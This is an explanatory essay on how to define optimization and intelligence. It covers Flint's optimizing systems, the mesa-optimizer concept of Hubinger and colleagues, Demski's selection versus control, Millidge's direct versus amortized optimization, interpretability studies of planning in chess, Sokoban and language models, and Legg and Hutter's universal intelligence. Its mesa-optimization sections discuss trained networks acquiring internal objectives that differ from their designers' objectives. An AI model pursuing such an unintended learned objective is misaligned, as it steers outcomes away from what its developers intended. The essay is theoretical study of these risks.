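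Filan was not satisfied with this and replied that the liver clearly optimizes some things, because it helps keep the body stable. But he had asked whether it optimizes income, and he thinks it doesn't. Flint's test can support that answer. If a person loses a job, they look for another one, but their liver does nothing different. If they swallow a poison, the liver starts breaking it down. We can therefore say which disturbances a part responds to, even when we can't divide the whole system neatly into an optimizer and its surroundings.

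### Attractors and agents

Mathematicians use the term "attractor" for a set of states toward which a system tends from many starting points. Flint says his concept is very close to that of a system with one or more attractors. A reviewer of the essay found the definition useful but not especially novel, and considered the clause about disturbance redundant. A disturbance either leaves the system inside the basin, where it still tends toward the target, or pushes it out.

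The reviewer is right about single disturbances, but repeated ones can keep a system from reaching its target. If someone adds 0.1 to the guess after every step of the square-root program, every guess is well inside the basin, but the program settles at about 1.53 instead of 1.414. To predict this, we need to know how quickly the system recovers as well as how wide the basin is.

Flint mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which the system repeats a loop. This contradicts his earlier, sounder judgement that a satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push. A pendulum clock would be a better example, because its mechanism restores the usual swing after a small knock.

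If any system with an attractor counts as an optimizer, the definition covers many things that have little to do with minds. The reviewer worried that a theory of the risks from optimization would then have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions from those for AI. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, still counts very simple systems with attractors as optimizers. It concedes that they are not impressive examples and says that agents are the more interesting class.

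That position is consistent, but it leaves the hard part to the definition of an agent. The reviewer suggests that an agent also learns. It can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, while a ball that rolls to the bottom of one valley can't find its way out of a maze.

Flint says that optimizing systems are a larger class than goal-directed agents but a smaller one than AI services, a category he takes from the researcher Eric Drexler. A neural network that identifies a face in a single pass is an AI service but not an optimizing system, and a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent. The reviewer pointed out that a tree isn't an AI either, and asked for an example of an AI that optimizes without being an agent. The square-root program might be one, if it counts as AI.

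### Different descriptions, different verdicts

Another objection is that the same object can pass or fail depending on which of its features we describe. If one end of a metal bar is hot and the other is cold, heat flows until the temperature is even. If we divide the bar into ten segments, each of which can have any of 100 temperatures, there are 10²⁰ possible patterns. Only 100 of them are even, so the bar seems to narrow the possibilities by about 60 bits. If someone warms one end again, the temperature evens out again. The bar will also keep doing this after losing a small piece, while a similar loss might disable a computer. Similarly, a plastic bottle cap springs back when someone squeezes it, so it is an optimizing system with respect to its shape.

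Flint's examples of systems that fail the test have the same problem. Billiard balls don't return to any particular arrangement, but on an ordinary table they always come to rest, however often someone moves them. They pass the test if the target set is "all the balls at rest". On a frictionless table with pockets, they would probably all end up in the pockets, so one could regard friction as a disturbance that usually stops them too early.

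A satellite in a low orbit tends to fall because drag from the thin air slows it down, so it is an optimizing system if the target is wreckage on the ground. If we add a rocket that corrects its course, it can become an optimizing system whose target is a particular orbit, and the drag that helped it reach the first target is then a disturbance.

We can also make a system look more powerful by adding irrelevant variables. Suppose a program resets ten extra bits to zero at every step. This multiplies the number of starting states by 1,024 without adding target states, so the apparent narrowing grows by 10 bits. Similarly, a program that sets one variable to zero would seem to optimize eight times as much with a 64-bit variable as with an 8-bit one, though the task is no harder. The commenter who raised this suggested choosing the simplest adequate configuration space, but people may disagree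 about which one that is. Ideally, the results of two observers using different descriptions of a system would differ by at most a fixed amount, but the commenter suspected that this might be impossible.

Conway's Game of Life shows that the problem remains even when everyone agrees on the configuration space. In the game, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A square block of four live cells stays as it is. If we remove one of the cells, it comes back at the next step. But if we add a live cell diagonally touching one corner, the block turns into a stable five-cell shape. So the block is a very weak optimizing system if the only disturbance we consider is the removal of a cell, but not if we also require it to survive additions.

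An empty board returns to being empty after someone adds a single live cell, because the cell dies at once. If that makes the board an optimizing system, then every unchanging pattern is one too, since a lone cell placed far away from it will also die. To avoid a definition this broad, we have to decide which disturbances matter and how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. Flint's definition requires only that the target set be small.

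### Entropy

Flint originally defined optimizing systems as physically closed, meaning that nothing enters or leaves. This is hard to reconcile with physics because, at the most detailed level, the known laws never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. Eight starting states must lead to eight different later states, so no set of exact states can shrink.

A ball can still settle at the bottom of a valley, because friction turns its motion into heat. Different starting points lead to the same resting place but to different movements of the atoms in the ball, the ground and the air. The set of possible positions shrinks only in a description that leaves out those movements. Likewise, a commenter pointed out that when a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, the number of ways to arrange the atoms increases, even though the mushroom looks more orderly than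 the soil.

One repair is to add a power source and somewhere for the disorder to go. If the ball could have been in any of 1,024 places and ends up in one, at least 10 bits of disorder must go elsewhere. The bottle cap that let molecules in but not out would also need a power source. Without one, sorting the molecules would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which an isolated system tends toward disorder.

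Flint himself suggests assuming an outside source of power, though for a different reason. Anything in a sealed chamber eventually decays, so no tree or robot stays at its target forever. Alternatively, he suggests asking only whether a system tends toward its target up to some time T. Both changes are sensible, but a system with outside power is no longer closed.

The universe has nothing outside it, and how strongly it optimizes depends on how finely we describe its states. According to Flint, almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. A commenter replied that if we describe the universe only by properties like temperature and density, it is heading from a vast number of possible states toward a single uniform one, which makes it an extremely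 powerful but very slow optimizing system. The answer for the metal bar also depends on the description. It seems to narrow 10²⁰ patterns to 100 when we list temperatures, but nearly all arrangements of its atoms already have an almost even temperature.

Dovetail discusses the related case of ergodic systems, whose states eventually spread out over the whole configuration space. Such a system can't stay in a small target set forever. Dovetail points out that many physical systems obey ergodic laws yet seem to contain optimization, and suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path. This fits well with Flint's time limit.

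### Systems with no path or no destination

Some programs find the best option without moving toward it step by step. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can take the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x, which gives 3. A commenter considered this a clear case of optimization that Flint's definition leaves out, because there is no series of guesses to disturb.

One reply is that the computer still goes through a series of physical states. But if someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through the calculation, the program returns 4 instead of 3 and never corrects the mistake. It can recover only from changes to the place where it will store the answer, because it overwrites whatever was there, and a program that always prints 3 can do the same. Flint's definition therefore separates gradient descent from algebra, though both solve the same problem. This distinction makes sense for studying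 which systems recover from interference, but not for a general account of finding the best option.

Other systems follow a path that has no endpoint. If a driver wants to go as fast as possible, no set of speeds can serve as the target. With a target of "at least 100 kilometres an hour", 100 and 200 are equally good, and any higher threshold also fails to distinguish between the speeds above it. Flint noticed the same problem with a person who wants money, since a bank balance has no upper limit.

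*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from success metrics, which an agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For a biological agent, the target state might be eating an ice cream, and the success metric the value conveyed by the resulting reward signal. Agents typically pursue target states because they are optimizing for a success metric, but a driver optimizing for speed has a success metric and no final target state.

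Dovetail's *Optimization* avoids the problem by defining an optimizing system as one that moves up a given ordering of states. A car that accelerates from 100 to 200 kilometres an hour moves up the ordering by speed, even though that ordering has no top. A capped bottle that sits still doesn't move up any ordering. Dovetail measures the strength of optimization by how far up the ordering the system moves and for how long. If the states have probabilities, one can also measure the strength in bits. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for the number of bits per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the total.

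After the event, one can make an ordering fit almost any system by ranking each state it passed through above the one before. By that ordering, a leaf blowing down a street was optimizing for exactly the route it took. Dovetail doesn't consider this a serious threat but says a good definition should explain what is wrong with it. Choosing the ordering in advance would help, and so would disturbing the system, as Flint recommends. If someone carries the leaf back a few metres, it probably won't take the same route again, so the ordering that fitted the first route won't fit the second. Dovetail doesn't include this check in its definition but treats robustness as a further measure, for cases where one can locate an optimizer in some part of the system.

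## Optimization as search inside a system, or as steering the world

Flint's definition depends on how a system responds to disturbance, regardless of its internal workings. By contrast, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system.

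Under this definition, behaviour alone never makes something an optimizer. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly and always make the same moves. The first plays out every possible continuation before it moves (255,168 complete games from an empty board) and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The second looks up its move in a table that covers the game's 5,478 possible positions. Only the first is an optimizer, because the second doesn't search. The table is a product of optimization, like a bottle cap, since someone had to search to fill it in, but it doesn't optimize anything itself.

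Most AI systems come from a search of this kind, because gradient descent looks for network settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its scoring rule the base objective. The trained network usually isn't an optimizer. If it does search for options that score well on some objective, they call the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta") and that objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good results.

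Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. The observer may infer the wrong one, as would someone who watched Alexander's strawberry robot only by day. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, which gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else, but it is uninformative. They expect mesa-optimizers to have more informative behavioural objectives, because a mesa-optimizer uses the same objective to choose all its outputs. They concede in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals.

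### Trying options or staying on course

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argued that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries out and scores many options before it outputs one. His standard example is simulated annealing, which a delivery company might use to plan a short route for a van. The program starts with any route, swaps two stops at random and keeps the new route if it is shorter. It sometimes keeps a longer one too, so that it doesn't get stuck with a route that no single swap can improve. The probability of keeping a longer route is e^(−d/T), where d is the extra distance and the program gradually lowers T. When T is 2 km, the program has a 37% chance of keeping a route that is 2 km longer. When T has fallen to 0.4 km, the chance is less than 1%.

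The program can try any route and find out how long it is, and trying a bad route doesn't make the others worse. Only the final route matters. The van's driver gets only one trip. A wrong turn wastes time and changes which roads are within reach, and the driver won't know how long the trip takes until it is over. Demski calls driving the van a control process.

The difference affects how we measure optimization power. We can compare the program's route with others drawn at random from an explicit list. But to judge the driver, we have to imagine trips that never happened and choose a baseline for them, as we did with the friend driving to the airport. A controller may also contain no objective function, in which case we have to infer one.

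Simulated annealing is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, and Demski classifies it as a selection process. A thermostat has a sensor, a way of heating the house, and a rule that turns on the heat when the reading is too low. Most thermostats also explicitly represent the target temperature. But a thermostat doesn't compare possible actions, so it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Demski counts it as a simple control process.

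Demski describes a plant as a very complex thermostat. It has no obvious representation of a target, yet it achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants aren't "trying" to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution has already chosen. Demski thinks a definition of optimization that excludes plants leaves out something powerful, though he doesn't claim that plants search.

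A guided missile may come closer to meeting the 2019 definition. Suppose a missile is 2 km from a target moving sideways at 100 metres per second, and needs about four seconds to reach it. The missile should aim about 400 metres ahead of the target's present position. An onboard computer could calculate this from a simple model of the target's motion and an explicit objective of hitting the target. But it uses a formula and never compares different paths, so the missile still has no goal in the 2019 sense. Demski says he isn't sure how real missiles work.

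A chess program is both a control process and a selection process. It acts as a controller in a real game, where it can't take back a move and each move changes which moves are possible later. But it selects each move by searching through many continuations, which also makes it an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a very powerful controller. He says such a controller seems clearly like an agent, but suspects that things become agent-like before this stage.

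### Searching a map, acting in the world

A controller can do well when measured by its internal search and badly when measured by how it steers the world. Suppose a van's navigation program has an old map and finds the best of 1,024 routes on it, which is 10 bits of optimization. If the route crosses a bridge that has since closed, the van may arrive no sooner than if the driver had turned at random. Demski compares mixing up the two measures to confusing a map with the territory.

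*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws a similar distinction using a pile of rocks. Someone who wants the heaviest rock could search the territory by comparing the rocks directly on a balance, or search a map by weighing each rock and looking through the weights in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet method gives the wrong answer if the scale drifts, someone corrupts the data or the person picks up the wrong rock, whereas the direct comparison depends only on the balance. Natural selection searches the territory, because real organisms live or die, while a chess program searches a map, though a very accurate one.

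Searches and controllers also combine in other ways. Engineers may train a robot's network in a simulation, in which case a selection process produces a controller. A search may also need a controller to guide it. If a carmaker can afford to crash only 20 prototypes, deciding which design to test next is a control problem, because the carmaker can't undo a test. Some search algorithms build a model of which options are likely to score well and use it to choose what to try.

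### Looking for the dividing line

Demski considered several ways to make the distinction precise and found counterexamples to all of them. He began with the quality of feedback. If options are very easy to check, a program can check them all and output the best. If they are too hard to check, it has to commit to one without knowing how good it is, as a controller does. But a chess program can only estimate how good a move is, and training usually judges a network on a small sample of the data at each step, yet Demski still counts both as selection processes. And a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still wouldn't be a selection process.

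A problem can be one of control even if earlier choices don't change the later options. Demski puts a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit in this category because every play counts. Suppose a gambler has 100 plays on two slot machines, one that pays out 60% of the time and one that pays out 40%, and doesn't know which is which. No play changes the odds, but the plays used to find the better machine count toward the total. Playing each machine ten times and then the better one 80 times produces 58 wins on average, even if the test always identifies the better machine. Playing the better one throughout would produce 60.

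This led him to the contrast between "offline" and "online" algorithms. An offline algorithm is judged only by its end result, so a network in a laboratory can perform terribly for its first million steps. Every result matters for an online algorithm, such as a network that a website trains on live customers. Demski thinks this is the best of the definitions, but it misclassifies natural selection, which he considers obviously a selection process. Natural selection looks much more like an online algorithm, since it has no final output and conditions keep changing.

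Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Analysing something as selection means looking inside it for options and a way of evaluating them, while analysing it as control means asking how well it does in the world. We can analyse the training of a neural network as control too, by testing the finished network on new data. We can also analyse a controller as selection by treating it as if it were choosing from a list, as decision theory does. A chess program is worth analysing both ways. Demski says he is probably "still somewhat confused" about the whole issue.

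This suggestion explains why each attempt to sort objects ran into trouble, but Hubinger and colleagues' question remains. A chess program contains candidate moves with scores attached, whereas no part of a thermostat compares actions, even though we can describe it as if it had chosen the best possible one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical about goals in general. It treats goal-directedness as a sign of how well a formal model fits a system, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

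People still disagree about how to apply Demski's terms. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that a dancer practising a piece is carrying out a control process, while a student who wants to run a major company is so far from that goal that they first have to select a plan. A commenter replied that the student is also a case of control, because they get only one career. As a case closer to selection, the commenter suggested a dancer who learns half a dozen dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks the best. Both descriptions of the student make sense if we treat the student like a chess program, since comparing imagined careers is selection and living one of them is control.

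Ngo adds that people choose between plans partly to maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person", so the outermost process may be control after all. He also proposes replacing utility functions with "goal-models", which represent how an agent wants the world to be, as a world-model represents how it is. An architect may have a clear idea of the perfect cathedral but be unable to score every imperfect one. If so, an agent could have an explicit goal without the explicit objective function that the 2019 definition requires. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, since he doesn't have a precise account of world-models either.

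### Is search what makes a system dangerous?

A co-author of the 2019 paper welcomed Demski's distinction and explained that the paper had concentrated on search because he expected a searching system to behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. Given a very different input, it will still look for an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller without a search seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument. He also thought a distinction based purely on behaviour would be better, because behaviour causes the damage, but he and his co-authors hadn't found one.

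Demski answered that a controller like the missile, with a model of the world and an explicit objective but no search, might be simple and coherent. Any safety method that detected mesa-optimizers by the computing power they use for search would also miss it. The 2019 author doubted that such controllers could handle complicated tasks, since a missile that had to find a good target for itself and evade countermeasures would probably need to search. Neither could say exactly where search begins. Demski asked whether a complex algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, should count as search.

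Adam Shimi calls search "internal optimization" and what Flint's definition describes "external optimization". Shimi proposed that every internal optimizer is also an external one, but not the other way round. The navigation program with the old map seems to be a counterexample, since it searches successfully without moving anything in the world toward its goal. Shimi's answer was that the search pushes the computer's own memory toward a small set of states. The claim then holds for searches that improve a guess step by step, but only if the memory counts as part of what the system optimizes, which makes the claim less useful to anyone worried about what happens outside the computer.

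In 2020 Demski applied his distinction to trained models, separating mesa-search, in which a model has learned to search, from mesa-control, in which it has learned to steer toward something without necessarily searching. The discussion concerned networks trained on many bandit problems. Even with their weights fixed, they could try the slot machines in a new problem and then stick with the best one. Some people saw this as a learning algorithm emerging inside the network. A critic replied that any good player has to respond to what it observes, as a network playing Pong responds to the position of the ball. Demski agreed that the result wasn't evidence of search. But he thought there was a fuzzy spectrum from learning a task to learning how to learn, and that the further along it a model is, the less its training data limits what it will do.

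### Solving each problem or learning the answers

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, divides optimizers by when they do their computation. A direct optimizer computes the best response to each new situation, for example by searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from a large set of solved problems to produce answers directly. The table for noughts and crosses is an extreme case of amortized optimization, but a network also has to estimate answers to problems that weren't in its training data.

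"Amortized" refers to spreading a large initial computation over many uses. Suppose a direct search takes 60 seconds per problem, while a trained network takes 0.01 seconds but first needs a million seconds of training. The network saves time overall after about 17,000 problems.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized optimizer would find the best prediction of the solutions in its data, and those may not be very good. Millidge expects this difference to affect safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer's behavior in new situations depends on how well its network generalizes, so he expects fewer sudden jumps in ability. Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target fits amortized optimizers, but Millidge says reward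 is the target for direct ones.

Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. It then used search to choose between moves. Humans seem to do both, acting out of habit in familiar situations and planning in difficult new ones. Millidge thinks the first human-level AI will probably be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortized optimization, though he is very uncertain.

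In his terms, the question of mesa-optimization is whether training an amortized optimizer can produce a direct optimizer inside it. This could happen if directly solving a problem is the best way to predict the answer. He thought powerful mesa-optimizers would be hard to fit inside the usual networks, which pass an input through a fixed number of layers without looping back. They might form more easily across several passes if a model can store notes and read them on later passes. A critic thought he was too confident, because we know very little about what networks with a fixed number of layers can do.

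### Do trained networks search?

Researchers can now partly answer this by examining what happens inside networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. They removed the search and tested only the part of the network that suggests moves, which processes each position once through 15 layers. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

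The network stores separate numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. Doing this at the tenth layer to the square where the piece would land on the third move had an average effect like a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares with no special role, the average effect was like a drop from 50% to 37%. They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple formula to predict the third move's landing square from the network's internal numbers. It was 92%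 accurate, compared with 15% when they used the same method on a network with random settings.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they say one might call search, so their result establishes only that the network meets part of the 2019 definition. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several sequences of moves, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Considering several sequences is closer to search, but to meet the definition, the network would also have to score them on an explicit objective and use the scores to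 choose among them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, provide the best evidence so far of something like a search. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody gave the network a planning algorithm or an explicit model of the game. Unlike Leela's network, it loops, performing three rounds of computation before each step.

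Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, andches its actions partly on the basis of them. They trained simple formulas to read from the agent's network, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the results usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

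They then rewrote the plans in levels specially designed to have a short route and a long one, changing the network's internal numbers to represent the long route. When they changed the plan for the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size did this in about 30% of cases. Rerouting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The plans therefore influence what the agent does.

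The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It is mostly examples in which the network first represents an obvious route, then switches to a longer one because the obvious route won't work. The tests were also designed to find plans, not an objective function that scores them. The agent fits Demski's description of a controller with a selection process inside more clearly than it fits the full 2019 definition. It also supports Millidge's suggestion that looping networks are a likely place for mesa-optimizers, although Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without loops.

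Language models can plan ahead too. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes for a couplet before it began the second line. After a first line ending in "grab it", researchers could detect the word "rabbit" in the model's internal activity. When they suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". This shows that a future word can shape the words before it, but not that the model scored the candidates. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can also search across many passes, as Millidge expected. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of plan to the way DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, corrects itself in writing.

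Finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search decides what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the Leela chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. The network often had the right move in a middle layer but gave a different one in the end. Using nearly the same filters that produced 23,601 solved puzzles, they found 8,648 puzzles with this "forgotten" solution, almost half of them forced checkmates. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, though they were somewhat weaker in the tests that altered the network.

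The right move in these puzzles usually sacrificed a piece, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. An optimizer in the 2019 sense that had both moves among its options and used this estimate as its objective would have picked the right one. The network can look ahead and can distinguish better positions from worse ones, but it doesn't reliably combine the two abilities. In the full engine, the external search combines them by comparing estimates for many positions.

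## Intelligence as success across many goals

A chess engine can search millions of positions and still be unable to play draughts. Most people who define intelligence want it to include some breadth, which neither searching nor steering guarantees. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One psychologist defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and another as the capacity to acquire capacity. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky dismisses the dictionaries' and psychologists' definitions as "mere black boxes containing human parts". If intelligence is defined as the ability to learn, reason and understand, readers can apply the definition to people, but it won't help them build a machine that understands.

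Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, noticed three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because these abilities help an agent succeed in many environments, so the definition already implies them.

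Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted the definition in *Universal Intelligence* to cover machines, which ruled out some familiar measures. They point out that an IQ score compares a person with a group. This would work poorly for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would change whenever technology improved. Comparing species by their number of offspring could make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth.

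### The formula for universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* turns the sentence into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

An agent is any rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, as in reinforcement learning. Rewards let a tester set goals for agents that don't understand language, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog. An environment is computable if a program could simulate it, including the probabilities of any chance events.

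V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and it can't exceed 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time and has a V of 0.5. One who picks 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time and has a V of 0.33. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, always guessing one head earns 0.32 on average, while always guessing two earns 0.64. An agent that adapts to the coins will therefore do better across both environments than one that sticks to the same guess.

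K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal computer, called the reference machine, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite sum.

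Giving more weight to simple environments is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number. An intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simpler rules.

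They accept that the preference sometimes leads to disaster. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. But the version with the gun takes longer to describe. If its description needs ten more bits, the fatal game has about a thousandth of the harmless game's weight, so the player who spots the pattern does better over both games.

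IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A very basic learning program would score higher by keeping a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would do, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses.

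Critics have attacked the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some weighting is unavoidable, though, because Wolpert and Macready's No Free Lunch theorems show that no search method beats another when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't count all environments equally, but this means that any ranking of agents depends on the weights.

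### Which machine?

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in them, while agent B scores 0.5 in each. A's total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125 and B's is 0.4375, so A is more intelligent. On another reference machine, the shortest program for the first environment might be three bits long instead of one, and the shortest program for the third might be one bit long instead of three. The weights would then be 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. A's total would drop to 0.2125 and B's would still be 0.4375, so B would be more intelligent.

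For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. A 200-bit translation program adds little to a compressed file of a million bits. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so 200 bits can change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor if the machine was simple and the agents were highly intelligent.

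Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be about as large as the scale allows. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier, which has the highest possible universal intelligence. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do the full calculation.

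Suppose AIXI, built with an ordinary reference machine, starts by going left. One can design a second reference machine that gives 99% of the weight to a single environment, where going left first means never earning any reward and any other first move earns the maximum. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that goes right and then does nothing scores at least 0.99.

AIXI can also be stupid if we build it with a badly chosen machine. Suppose the machine gives about 99.9% of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows a certain policy, such as always choosing the same slot machine. After the first departure from that policy, the environment gives no reward ever again. AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. It never discovers that the punishment doesn't exist, because it would have to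 depart from the policy to find out. With a suitably bad policy, this version of AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value when the score is measured with an ordinary machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. They deliberately built machines that skew the measure, so their proofs don't show that switching between two everyday programming languages would change whether a dog scores higher than Deep Blue. But they do refute the claim in *Universal Intelligence* that the measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria.

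One response is to allow only "natural" machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick them out. We could require a short translation program between any permitted machine and an ordinary one, but the machine in the slot-machine example can imitate an ordinary one with a translation program of only ten bits. We would also first have to decide which machine is ordinary. Markus Müller tried letting universal machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, to see which machines would turn up most often in the long run. He found that the proportions never settle down. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer: a class of natural machines, if one exists, can't include every machine that someone could make by reweighting the others.

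*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. This would at least make results comparable, and people could still write programs in their favourite languages and translate them. But switching machines can change which of two agents ranks higher, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two lengths is greater.

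### From a definition to a test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for computing K. To know that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those may run for years without our knowing whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and that the two can differ. They compare intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

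One practical substitute is the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed before Legg and Hutter proposed universal intelligence. It asks people or programs to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and it rates each sequence by a computable measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for a million steps therefore counts as about 30 bits. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that predicting a sequence is passive, whereas success in the world also requires acting on it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test that uses large language models as a reference.

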